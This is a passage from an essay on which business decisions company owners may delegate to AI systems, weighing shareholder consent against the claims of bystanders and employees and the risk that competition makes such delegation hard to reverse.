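Evidence of skill at mergers is also lacking for human executives. An executive who has made three successful acquisitions may have been lucky, so a company can't claim that people have proved themselves at mergers while AI systems have not. The case for leaving such a decision with people has to rest mainly on their right to make it, their duty to answer for it, and how hard it would be to undo.

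### What owners may delegate

The argument from self-determination is weaker inside a company than in a country. Employees don't govern themselves when a human manager decides whom to dismiss, so they lose no vote if software decides instead. The manager's authority comes from the owners, from contracts and from law. A woman who owns a bakery outright can let an AI system set her prices, even if it sets them badly, because most of the money at risk is hers. Shareholders in a large company can't each decide how it is run, but they can usually sell their shares, which is much easier than leaving a country. Owners may therefore reasonably delegate some decisions that a public should not.

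Shareholders' consent covers only their own interests. The neighbours of a chemical plant haven't agreed to let an AI system decide when to skip a safety inspection, and the shareholders can't agree on their behalf. One principle in Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) is that when AI systems take high-stakes actions that affect bystanders' physical wellbeing or property, it must be possible to trace those actions to a responsible person or an organisation that people control. The neighbours would then have someone to hold responsible, but an AI system could still have the final say about the inspection.

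Employees have stronger claims than bystanders in some ways, because they depend on the company for their income and have agreed to follow its instructions. They can fairly ask for reasons and for a chance to change the result. In Britain, an employer that plans 20 or more redundancies at one workplace within 90 days must consult the employees' representatives, with a view to reaching agreement. If an AI system has already made a decision that nobody will reopen, the consultation is a sham, as it would be if a stubborn human director had made the decision. Employees therefore have a claim to be heard by someone with the power to change the plan, and a company can't meet that claim by proving that its system is usually right.

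Boudreaux's first reason why authority may be hard to take back applies less to a company than to a society, because a company's owners keep the legal right to switch the system off and courts can enforce that right. The other two reasons apply fully. If the packaging manufacturer dismisses its 12 buyers and turns purchasing over to an AI system, it could later hire experienced buyers from its competitors. But if every competitor has done the same, there may be none to hire, and all of the companies may find the decision very hard to reverse.

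Competition could also leave owners less free to refuse than they appear. If the manufacturer earns 4% on its sales and an AI-run rival cuts prices by 3%, matching the cut would cost the manufacturer about three quarters of its profit. Ball conceded at Harvard that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". Society could then hand over much of its economy to AI through thousands of separate business decisions, each of which the owners had a right to make.

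This is a serious objection to leaving the matter to owners, and it resembles a complaint about AI companies. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that Amodei can't consistently praise democratic control while building machines to replace people, because "No one voted for this". Voters don't normally approve new products, so the lack of a vote doesn't by itself make one illegitimate. The lack of a vote matters more if the product could remove choices that voters would otherwise have had. A public that wanted to keep those choices would probably need rules that bind every company, because an owner who kept her buyers on principle would be paying for it alone.
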